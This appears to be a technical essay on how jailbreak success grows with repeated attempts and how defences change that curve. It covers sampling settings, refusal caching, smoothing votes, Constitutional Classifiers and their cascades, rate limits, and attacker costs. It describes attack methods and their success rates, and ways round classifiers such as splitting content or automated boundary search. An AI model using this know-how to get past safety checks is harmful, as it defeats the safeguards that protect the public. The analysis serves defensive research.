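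Some providers no longer let customers set the temperature, though their aim wasn't to keep it low. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, which limit sampling to the most likely tokens. Some values cause an error. In 2025, Anthropic still let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top_p, but not both. OpenRouter, which passes queries to many companies' models, lists all three settings as removed in Claude Opus 4.7 and ignores them. OpenAI's GPT-5 models support only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message a developer posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's user forum. Some later models in the series, such as GPT-5.4, accept other values only when the customer turns reasoning off.

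Fixing the temperature at 1 leaves the sampling randomness in place and only prevents an attacker from raising it. It also prevents honest users from lowering it. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another thread on the forum, a developer points out that sampling settings help to get the model's top choice in classification or judging tasks, and to get code without errors.

Even temperature 0 doesn't make answers fully repeatable. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can change with how a server splits up the work. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Hughes and colleagues saw such variation in the hosted models they tested. Larsen ran each request five times at temperature 0, and between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests, depending on the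 model, got differing verdicts, compared with 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of the differences at temperature 0 came from the judge, whose noise alone explains at least nine of the 81 requests with differing verdicts for Qwen 2.5 7B. A changed verdict can also mean a move from refusal to a partial answer, and five runs reveal little about rare failures.

Fixing the seed is another way to make answers repeatable. The seed is the number from which the software generates its random draws, so the same prompt with the same seed gives the same answer unless rounding differences change it. If a provider derived the seed from the text of each prompt, an attacker would gain almost nothing by repeating a prompt at any temperature, and different prompts would still get varied answers. But changing a single character would produce a new seed and a new draw, so an attacker who varies the wording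 on every attempt would be unaffected. The method would also prevent honest users from getting a different answer by asking the same question again.

Some APIs return several answers to one prompt in a single call, which saves computation because the server processes the prompt only once. A provider could allow only one answer per call, which would slightly increase the computation an attacker needs without changing the chance that any given answer is harmful. With Biroli's fit for a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and assuming that processing a prompt takes as much computation as writing an answer, returning several answers per call makes the attack at most about 1.4 times as efficient. The limit would also remove this saving for honest users who compare several drafts.

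### Reusing an earlier refusal

A stronger option is to store refusals. When a new prompt means the same as one the model has already refused, the provider returns the earlier refusal without running the model again. If the matching were perfect, every attempt after the first refusal would fail, and the attack success rate would stay at its first-attempt value. For the Best-of-N attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate would be about 3% instead of 78%.

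Real matching would miss some altered versions. If it caught 99% of them at random, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would still get about 100 fresh answers. That is equivalent to dividing p by 100, so the defence would change only the offset. It would do worse if the matching missed the versions most likely to get past the model's refusals.

The harm to honest users depends on how broadly the provider defines "the same meaning". A question about detecting a poison can look like one about using it, and a system using a broad definition would refuse both. Storing refusals would also make mistaken ones permanent, whereas a user whose harmless question is refused by chance can currently ask again.

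Larsen ran each request 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B and found that 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same verdict, compared with none of the requests about self-harm. These results suggest that storing the first verdict would matter most for borderline requests, where that verdict would depend heavily on chance. A provider could limit the damage by storing refusals only for its most dangerous topics, where it may accept more false refusals.

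### Making several copies vote

A provider can also add randomness of its own. Smoothing defences make several altered copies of each prompt, run the model on all of them and refuse unless most of the copies get an answer. If three copies each comply independently with probability p, the chance that at least two comply is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

or about 3p² when p is small. A p of one in 1,000 becomes about three in a million. By the power rule, this halves the exponent. In the typical curve, the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 attempts rises from 13% to 44%, and after a million attempts from 3% to 22%.

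All of this depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose again that p is one in 1,000, but only on average, because one wording in 500 gets a harmful answer half of the time and the others never do. When the attacker tries one of the wordings that work and all three copies are equally vulnerable to it, at least two of them comply half of the time. The attacker's overall chance is still one in 1,000, so the vote has not reduced it.

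The repeat rates from Hughes and colleagues show that two runs of the same model are far from independent when attacked with the same prompt. If a provider ran every prompt twice at temperature 1 and required both runs to comply, a prompt that had passed once would pass again between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model. The attacker could make up for this with roughly two to seven times as many attempts. At temperature 0, the two runs would nearly always agree, so the second would add almost no protection.

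The copies therefore have to differ enough that a wording that worked by luck stops working. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first makes random changes to the characters or words of each copy. It then repairs the copy, for example by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing it or translating it. The model answers each repaired copy, and a judge counts how many answers comply. An earlier method, SmoothLLM, only scrambles the characters, which can leave the model with text it can't interpret.

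The hardest test used PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's answers. For each defence, the table shows PAIR's success rate and the share of ordinary instructions that the target model still followed correctly.

| Target model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM | PAIR, Disrupt-and-Rectify | Instructions, no defence | Instructions, SmoothLLM | Instructions, Disrupt-and-Rectify |
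|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 60% | 22% | 38.1% | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12% | 8% | 2% | 36.6% | 17.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 28% | 12% | 61.6% | 31.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56% | 40% | 16% | 63.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% |

Repairing the copies clearly helps. SmoothLLM cut the models' accuracy on ordinary instructions by between a third and a half, while the new method cut it by less than a tenth and stopped more attacks. But the tested models are old, and PAIR is designed to succeed within a few dozen queries. None of the tests sent a defended model thousands of attempts at the same request, so they don't show whether the exponent halves.

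Other results in the paper suggest that copies often fail together. The defence cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends a string of gibberish, from 95.2% to zero on Vicuna, as expected if scrambling and repair destroy the string. AutoDAN-Turbo combines several jailbreak strategies in readable text, and its success rate fell only from 80% to 38% on Vicuna and from 64% to 31% on GPT-3.5-turbo. Paraphrasing keeps a prompt's meaning, so an attack that relies on that meaning can survive in every copy.

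Adding copies also made little difference. GCG succeeded on 0.5% to 1.0% of requests to Llama-2 with two copies, depending on how the software altered the text, and on up to 0.8% with ten. These rates come from very few successes, but they are consistent with a handful of prompts getting nearly every copy to comply.

The guarantee in the paper's title is also too weak for an attacker with many attempts. Lin and colleagues prove that, with n copies, the chance of a harmful prompt passing the vote is at most ε if each copy refuses with a probability of at least

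1/2 + √(log(1/ε) / 2n).

A probability can't exceed 1, so with ten copies the smallest ε that the theorem can guarantee is about one in 150. A guarantee of one in a million needs at least 28 copies, even if every copy is certain to refuse. The theorem's bound is very loose. If each of ten copies refuses 98% of the time, the guaranteed ε is about one in 100, while the exact chance that six or more comply is about one in 80 million. But that 98% applies to one prompt, and an attacker who keeps changing the prompt may find one that is refused much less often.

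One could measure how much the copies' failures overlap by running the Best-of-N attack against a voting defence and recording how many copies comply on each attempt. If three copies failed independently on a request with p = 1%, exactly two would comply about a hundredth as often as exactly one. If two complied nearly as often as one, the vote would be changing little more than the offset.

Honest users' queries also have to go through the vote. In Lin and colleagues' timings, an undefended answer took 0.7 seconds, two copies took 1.6 seconds and ten took 7.7 seconds. A provider would pay for those extra runs on all its traffic, unless it first identified suspicious prompts and used the vote only on those.

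## What do output classifiers do to the curve?

An output classifier can stop a harmful answer after the model has failed to refuse, so an attacker succeeds only if the model produces such an answer and the classifier lets it through. If the classifier passes a share q of the harmful answers, the attacker's chance of success per attempt falls from p to p · q. The effect on the curve depends mostly on how q varies between requests.

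### Stopping an answer in time

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that uses two classifiers, each a language model fine-tuned for a narrow task. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, without seeing the prompt. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

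A provider that shows text as the model generates it can't take back what the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by cutting each answer off where the classifier would have stopped it. Of 10,000 attacks, 117 had already produced something harmful by then, compared with 330 that the system didn't block at all. A provider could avoid this by holding back each answer until the classifier has read all of it, but users would have to wait.

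An output classifier's effectiveness also depends on the software around it. During one test, a bug let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and the result looked like a successful jailbreak until the researchers found the cause.

### The threshold and honest users

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues first decided how many wrongful blocks they would accept, for instance a rise in refusals of at most half a percentage point on a collection of real multi-turn conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

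Even at a very low error rate, most blocked queries are harmless, because harmful queries are rare. Suppose ten queries in a million are harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 0.05% of the rest. For every million queries, it would block nine or ten harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones.

These mistakes also fall heavily on users with advanced chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder scientific questions. They blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that a small classifier can't interpret advanced chemistry well enough.

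### How the second layer changes the exponent

If q is the same for every request, the classifier divides every p by the same number, which only changes the offset.

Now suppose that q varies between requests, independently of p, and that the share of requests with q below a small number x is proportional to x^a. For a request with a given q, the product p · q is below x when p is below x/q. By the tail rule for p, this is true of a share K · (x/q)^b of requests. Averaging over q gives

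K · x^b · E[q^(−b)],

where E means the average over requests. If a is greater than b, that average is a finite number. The exponent stays at b, and the classifier again changes only the offset. If a is smaller than b, requests with a tiny q make the average infinite, and the approximation fails. Swapping the roles of p and q then gives an exponent of a. The whole system therefore has the smaller of the two exponents, and a classifier improves the exponent only if very low pass rates are more common than very low values of p. (If a and b are equal, the exponent stays the same but the failure rate falls slightly more slowly, by a logarithmic factor.)

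A classifier that blocks every harmful answer to some requests creates a floor.

The table applies these cases to the typical curve, AFR@N = 2N^(−0.3). All three classifiers let through 13% of harmful answers on average, and their pass rates are unrelated to how hard it is to get the model to answer each request.

| Classifier | AFR@1,000 | AFR@10,000 | AFR@100,000 | AFR@1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
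| None | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Passes 13% on every request | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Pass rate varies, a = 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Blocks 87% of requests completely, passes the rest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Each of the three classifiers cuts the success rate of a single attempt to about an eighth, so a test with one attempt per request would show no difference between them. After a million attempts, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed ranges from 6% to 87%, depending on the classifier.

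If p and q are not independent, the result can fall outside these cases. When the requests that are hard to get past the model are also hard to get past the classifier, the exponent can be lower than either layer's own. For example, if q equaled p on every request, the product would be p², and the exponent would halve. But the classifier would then most readily pass the requests that the model most readily answers. For a short list of very dangerous requests, a provider would want a classifier that is strictest where the model is weakest.

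### When both layers fail on the same wording

The product p · q gives the right answer only if q describes the harmful answers that this particular attack produces. A provider that measures the classifier on one set of prompts and the model on another can badly overestimate the protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact chance that two layers both fail on the same prompt:

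p1 · p2 + ρ · √(p1(1 − p1) · p2(1 − p2)),

where p1 and p2 are the layers' separate failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose the model fails on 1% of an attacker's prompts and the classifier on 5%. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on 0.05% of prompts, a 20-fold improvement over the model alone. If ρ is just 0.2, both fail on 0.48%, and the improvement is only about twofold.

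Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model, and attacked each one separately with 100 harmful requests. The attacks on different safeguards tended to succeed on the same requests. But successes in two separate runs of the attack on the undefended model were also correlated, at 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Much of the overlap came from differences in how hard the requests were. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the association for pairs that didn't include the guard classifier, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks prompts and answers.

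The guard classifier provided nearly all of the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect. A different attack, in which a second model rewrites its own prompts, succeeded against the guard classifier 19% of the time with only a thirtieth of the search budget. A pass rate measured against one attack may therefore be a poor predictor of the pass rate against another.

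Combining all seven safeguards also led to the refusal of 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% implied by their separate error rates.

Sometimes the correlation may favour the defender, because disguising a request or its answer well enough to fool a classifier can also confuse the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with two such attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

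### The first generation

Constitutional Classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model without safety training uses the rules to write both harmful and harmless examples. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the classifiers train on the result. When a new kind of attack appears, the provider can change the rules and generate new examples. Classifiers trained without the rules about harmless content caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of wrongful blocking.

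Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by paying people to attack it. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400) looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody found one, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's answer to count. However, the prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai.

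The researchers then replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different layers switched on. The safety-trained model alone gave a harmful answer to 14% of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. If this 28-fold reduction applied equally to every request, it would raise the share of unbroken requests about 2.7-fold on a curve with an exponent of 0.3. But the questions varied in difficulty, with attackers submitting more than 30 successful reports for the easiest and four for the hardest.

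A later version was much more practical. It cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a statistically insignificant increase of about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. But this version covered only chemical weapons. The improved method refused about 1.74% of production traffic when it used the prototype's broader rules.

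Anthropic opened the system to public attack for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it over about 3,700 hours. Four got it to answer all eight test questions, one with a method that Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier than a real attacker's because an automatic grader told them which answers were good enough, and because Anthropic didn't update the classifiers or act against accounts that kept triggering them.

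### Constitutional Classifiers++

The first generation of classifiers checked prompts and answers separately, which was its main weakness. Attackers could split harmful content into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

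Systems were compared by how often paid attackers found a high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The exchange classifier roughly halved that rate but cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers, so the next step was to reduce its cost.

The solution was a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small one can raise many false alarms because the larger one makes the final decision. In the first version, the larger classifier read only about 10% of traffic. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

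A cascade saves computation, but it protects less than two classifiers that can each block an exchange on their own. It blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attacker has to fool just one of them. If the first stage misses 1% of attacks and the second misses 5% of the rest, the cascade misses almost 6%. Two separate classifiers with those miss rates would miss 0.05%, assuming independent failures. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which also causes more false alarms.

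The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading and writing) into a harmfulness score. The model has already computed these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. The system averages the score over recent tokens to avoid reacting to a single odd one. If the average is high enough, a larger classifier also reads the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

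Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and combining them worked better than combining the two classifiers, even though the two classifiers used more compute. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this difference in mistakes as the condition for useful layering. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured it on recorded attacks, and a new attack could target both the probe and the classifier at once.

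| System | Cost relative to first generation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0. The refusal rate comes from a month of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the classifiers ran in the background without blocking anything. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The table's comparison is fairer because it uses a version of the first-generation design that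 Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt themselves. It shows a drop of about a third. The two systems without a probe had slightly lower refusal rates.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. The system is clearly much cheaper to run than its predecessors, but there is weaker evidence that it is more robust. Even if it had the same vulnerability rate as the rebuilt first generation, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would appear in its share of the queries. The target questions and the rewards also changed between tests.

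### What red-team hours measure

Human testers send queries much more slowly than a script can. In the test of the final system, they averaged about 114 an hour, and a script sending ten per second could match their total of 198,000 in five and a half hours. People make up for this by learning from each failure, so their results don't show what the same number of random variations would achieve. The rate of one vulnerability per 198,000 queries describes the search for an attack method and isn't an estimate of p. Once attackers have found a method, each further question may take only a few attempts.

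Counting universal jailbreaks also hides partial successes. Willison objected during the public test in 2025 that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The prototype's results support him. No single method got answers to all ten questions, but attackers got each question answered at least four times, so by the definition of ASR they succeeded on 100% of requests. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers exploited the grading, for example by being very long, and were less useful than their scores suggest.

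They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers at many steps. In an illustrative calculation, they assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer at 60% of the steps and a half-detailed one at the rest. For a 50-step process, they estimate that this would cut the chance of success about 100,000-fold compared with using an unprotected model.

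That result assumes that retries don't help. If each attempt had a 60% chance of success, five attempts would give the attacker a 99% chance of a detailed answer at each step. By the same calculation, the classifiers would reduce the chance of completing all 50 steps by only about a fifth. The 60% comes from the most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports, so it already reflects many attempts, though by a person rather than a script that could keep trying.

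The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks companies' safeguards with their cooperation, measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the institute's testers broke the first model in ten minutes with a publicly known method, and needed more than seven hours to break the second with a new method. They eventually found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

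The 40-fold increase is real progress, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. But an attacker has to put in those hours only once, before the first success, whereas dividing p by 40 would make every answer take 40 times as many attempts. Protection is also uneven, since the institute's testers often found the same model much easier to break outside biology, and some systems answered some of the harmful requests without any jailbreak.

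Automated attacks can beat classifiers that withstand nearly all human attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack using hundreds of thousands of queries beat Anthropic's classifiers, which human attackers had fully beaten only once in thousands of hours. The attack also beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, and both companies have since added countermeasures. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one alone. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their two-stage cascade also had universal jailbreaks, which outside experts found with automated tools, but only after substantial effort.

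### Classifiers on current models

When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, they send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of blocking it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, scores far higher. These results show that the classifiers detect ordinary cybersecurity work, but they don't measure how often someone trying to evade the classifiers would succeed.

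A false alarm inconveniences the user less if the query goes to a weaker model instead of being refused, so the provider can set a lower threshold. Users still notice the switch, and the blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" sends users to Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks. Its classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

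People also disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a list of the cyber harms that the classifiers are and aren't meant to stop, and a draft scale for jailbreak severity. It says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this doesn't show how many less severe ones there are or how many attempts they take.

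### The missing measurement

No published work seems to measure ASR@N for harmful requests with an output classifier switched on. The nearest evidence is on prompt injection and comes from the coding test in which Anthropic's safeguard probes cut the weaker attacker's success rate per attempt about sevenfold. If the probes let through the same share of attacks in every scenario, 200 attempts with them on should break as many scenarios as about 30 attempts without them. Comparing those two counts of broken scenarios would show whether the probes changed more than the curve's offset.

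Such curves do exist for defences trained into the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested several versions of Llama 2-7B against the Best-of-N attack. The table shows three of them. The second and third had defensive training, which the paper labels RT and CAT.

| Model | ASR@1,200 | ASR@7,200 | Fall in unbroken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 91.4% | 98.0% | 77% |
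| With RT | 40.7% | 58.0% | 29% |
| With CAT | 17.3% | 22.0% | 6% |

The paper's own method had the lowest final rate, 14.0%. These results suggest that training can do more than raise the offset, because under a straight power law, every row would lose the same fraction of its unbroken requests. They aren't conclusive, since a curve that steepens with N would also look flatter after a shift to the right. Researchers could answer much of the question with a similar table for classifiers.

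Output classifiers may do well against random augmentations, which scramble the request but usually leave the harmful answer in plain language. If a provider had filtered answers with the same grader and instructions as the Best-of-N experiment, it would have blocked nearly every answer counted as a success. An attacker would succeed only with answers that the provider's classifier allows and the attacker finds useful. Such answers are likely to be common for requests that resemble legitimate science and rare for blatantly harmful ones, so q probably varies widely between requests.

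A classifier's effect also depends on which topics it covers. One trained only on weapons questions may pass nearly everything about fraud, so on a broad benchmark it could create a floor for the weapons requests and leave the rest of the curve almost unchanged.

A provider could measure q without attacking the full system thousands of times. It could run the Best-of-N attack with the classifier off, continue after the first success, and keep every harmful answer with its prompt. It could then run the classifier on these records to get a pass rate for each request, and multiply that by the request's p to get the whole defended curve for this attack. For the hardest requests, the attack may produce too few harmful answers to estimate q. Samples from a model without safety training could help, though they may differ from the answers an attacker gets from the deployed model.

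## What do rate limits and query prices do to an attacker's budget?

Refusal training and output classifiers lower p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Rate limits and query prices restrict N, the number of attempts, without changing p. A rate limit caps how many attempts an attacker can make in a day, and a price determines how many they can buy with a given budget.

If an attacker makes r attempts a day at each request for t days, N is r · t, and the typical curve becomes

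AFR = 2(rt)^(−0.3).

A limit ten times as tight doubles AFR on any given date. But AFR still falls over time with the same exponent, so the attacker can cancel the change by waiting ten times as long. At 1,000 attempts a day per request, 25% of requests remain unbroken after one day and 13% after ten. At 100 attempts a day, the attacker reaches those same levels after 10 and 100 days.

### How long 10,000 attempts take

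Rate limits differ between providers, models and types of customer, and providers often raise them for customers who spend more. The table uses round numbers and assumes that one account continuously sends queries at the limit.

| Limit per account | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 100 days | 27 years |
| 5 a minute | 33 hours | 139 days |
| 50 a minute | 3 hours 20 minutes | 14 days |
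| 500 a minute | 20 minutes | 33 hours |

At 50 queries a minute, an attacker could make all 10,000 Best-of-N attempts at one request in an afternoon. Doing the same for all 159 HarmBench requests would take at most 22 days. With ten accounts it would take a tenth of the time, unless the provider recognises that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

An attacker can wait out a rate limit only if nothing changes in the meantime. The provider may replace the model or ban the account, and the attacker may have a deadline. In those cases the rate limit caps N, but a useful cap would have to be very low. Suppose a provider replaces its model every six months and wants to hold attackers to 3,000 attempts per request over that time, or about 16 a day. An ordinary rate limit counts all of a customer's queries, whatever they are about, so every customer would be limited to about 16 queries a day.

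Heavy honest users would suffer long before a limit became that tight. A company that wants to sort a million customer emails, one per query, needs 14 days at 50 queries a minute and 139 days at five. An AI agent can make hundreds of queries during one task. The researchers who made 10,000 attempts at each maths problem would have had to wait as long as an attacker making the same number of attempts. An attacker may tolerate the delay better than a business does, because a single good answer can be enough for the attacker, while the business runs into the limit every day.

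Raising prices has the same drawback. If a provider doubles its prices, an attacker with a fixed query budget can make half as many attempts, which raises AFR by a factor of 1.23. At the budget that used to buy 10,000 attempts per request, the share of requests that stay unbroken rises from 13% to 16%, while every honest customer's bill doubles.

### The cost of one answer

If each attempt at a request costs c, including an automatic check of the answer, and succeeds with probability p, a successful answer costs c/p on average. At 0.3 cents per attempt, that is 30 cents if 1% of attempts succeed, $30 if one in 10,000 succeeds, and $3,000 if one in a million succeeds.

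On the typical curve, half of the requests break within 100 attempts, at a cost of at most 30 cents per request. The average cost over all requests is much less informative. When b is below 1, very small values of p are so common that the average of 1/p is infinite, and any average from a real experiment depends mostly on when the attacker gave up.

Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 attempts on GPT-4o at $8.66, for an attack success rate of roughly 50%. This includes both the queries to GPT-4o and the GPT-4o judge that graded the answers. It must also be the total for all 159 requests, because if it covered only one, each attempt would cost nearly 9 cents, far more than OpenAI charged for a short prompt, an answer and a grade.

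The figure is probably too low. The listed costs rise almost exactly in proportion to N, reaching $866 for 10,000 attempts per request. But the software stopped trying a request after its first success, so early rounds covered more requests than later ones and should have cost more. The table seems to spread the cost of the whole run evenly over the rounds. If so, the published success rates imply about 274,000 attempts in total, at roughly 0.3 cents each. On that basis, the costs break down as follows.

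| Attempts per request | Requests newly broken | Estimated cost | Cost per newly broken request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 78 | $31 | $0.40 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 40 | $155 | $4 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 23 | $680 | $30 |

Successes in each row cost about eight to ten times as much as those in the row above. A power law predicts roughly this, because after N failed attempts on a request, the next attempt has about a b/N chance of succeeding. Even so, $30 is not much of a barrier for anyone who seriously wants the answer.

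Queries to the target are also only part of the attacker's cost. For cheap targets such as GPT-4o Mini, the judge made up 95% of the total. The full attack on GPT-4o Mini cost $321 and succeeded on 95% of the requests, and only about $16 went to queries to the target. If OpenAI had charged ten times as much for GPT-4o Mini, the attack would have cost about 45% more.

### Recognising a good answer

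The attacker needs a judge for the same reason a tester does, and the judge's mistakes cost the attacker money. Suppose the judge catches a share s of the useful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others. The attacker then needs 1/(ps) attempts on average to find one useful answer, and collects about f/(ps) false alarms along the way. If testing a flagged answer costs V, the expected total is

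c/(ps) + V · (1 + f/(ps)).

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of a judge of this kind with human labels on 600 answers. The judge marked 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. It missed 11.4% of the successes in cybersecurity and 33% in biology.

With those rates and p = 1 in 10,000, an attacker looking for a software exploit would need about 11,300 attempts and get 260 false alarms, while one looking for a biological protocol would need about 14,900 and get 343. A well-guarded model would probably produce fewer false alarms, because most of its answers are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

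The two attackers differ in V. A script can run each candidate exploit against a copy of the target software. At one cent per test, 260 false alarms cost $2.60. If a laboratory test costs $1,000 and takes a week, 343 false alarms cost $343,000 and take more than six years if the tests run one after another. When each attempt costs 0.3 cents and f is 2.3%, the attacker spends more on testing than on attempts once V exceeds about 13 cents.

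Both examples are simplified. An attacker who can't copy the target system has to test exploits on the real one and risks discovery each time. In biology, an expert could dismiss many false alarms by reading them, but a novice, who needs the model's help most, could not. A novice could collect several answers and trust the steps they share, but that takes several times as many attempts, and the model may make the same mistake in every answer.

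How long the laboratory barrier lasts depends on how often a compliant model's answers are correct. Timm and colleagues used a judge that checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. They cite recent research finding that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less as models become more capable. If nearly every compliant answer is correct, the attacker only has to tell compliant answers from refusals, which is cheap in any field.

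### Attacks that need fewer attempts

An attacker can also save money by raising p. Hughes and colleagues did this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by adding a second known technique to their random augmentations. According to the paper's table of detailed results, 218 attempts then achieved what had taken 6,000 without the second technique. That fits the 28-fold saving the paper reports, though its introduction gives the number as 274. The table also shows that matching 6,000 plain attempts on the same model took 149 attempts for GPT-4o, 353 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

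On Claude, the second technique saved proportionally less money than attempts, because it puts a long block of text before every request. If that block took 20,000 tokens, it would add 6 cents to each attempt at $3 per million input tokens, while a plain attempt costs about 0.3 cents in total. The attacker would make a 28th as many attempts at about 21 times the price each, and save only a quarter of the money. Discounts for repeated text wouldn't help much, because the software also altered the added text each time. On the other three models, the added text was short, so most of the saving would remain.

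If a provider limits queries, the combined attack on Claude would take a 28th as long as the plain attack, because it needs 218 attempts rather than 6,000. It would take longer than the plain attack if the provider limits input tokens, since those 218 attempts would use about 4.4 million tokens and 6,000 plain attempts of 50 tokens each would use only 300,000. Limiting both makes it harder for an attacker to reduce the number of attempts by using longer prompts.

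A universal jailbreak saves far more, because the attacker pays for the search only once. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random combinations of known techniques against several current models and counted those that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated that finding one would cost an attacker who already has their tools $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

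None of the combinations worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 random tries, so the share that work is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to fixed methods. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, partly because running them on hundreds of requests would have cost too much.

Such differences between models make any single provider's prices and limits less effective. If Anthropic charged ten times as much for Fable 5, an attacker could spend $58 on Grok instead, as long as Grok was capable enough for the task. A high price protects only answers that an attacker can't get from a cheaper or less guarded model.

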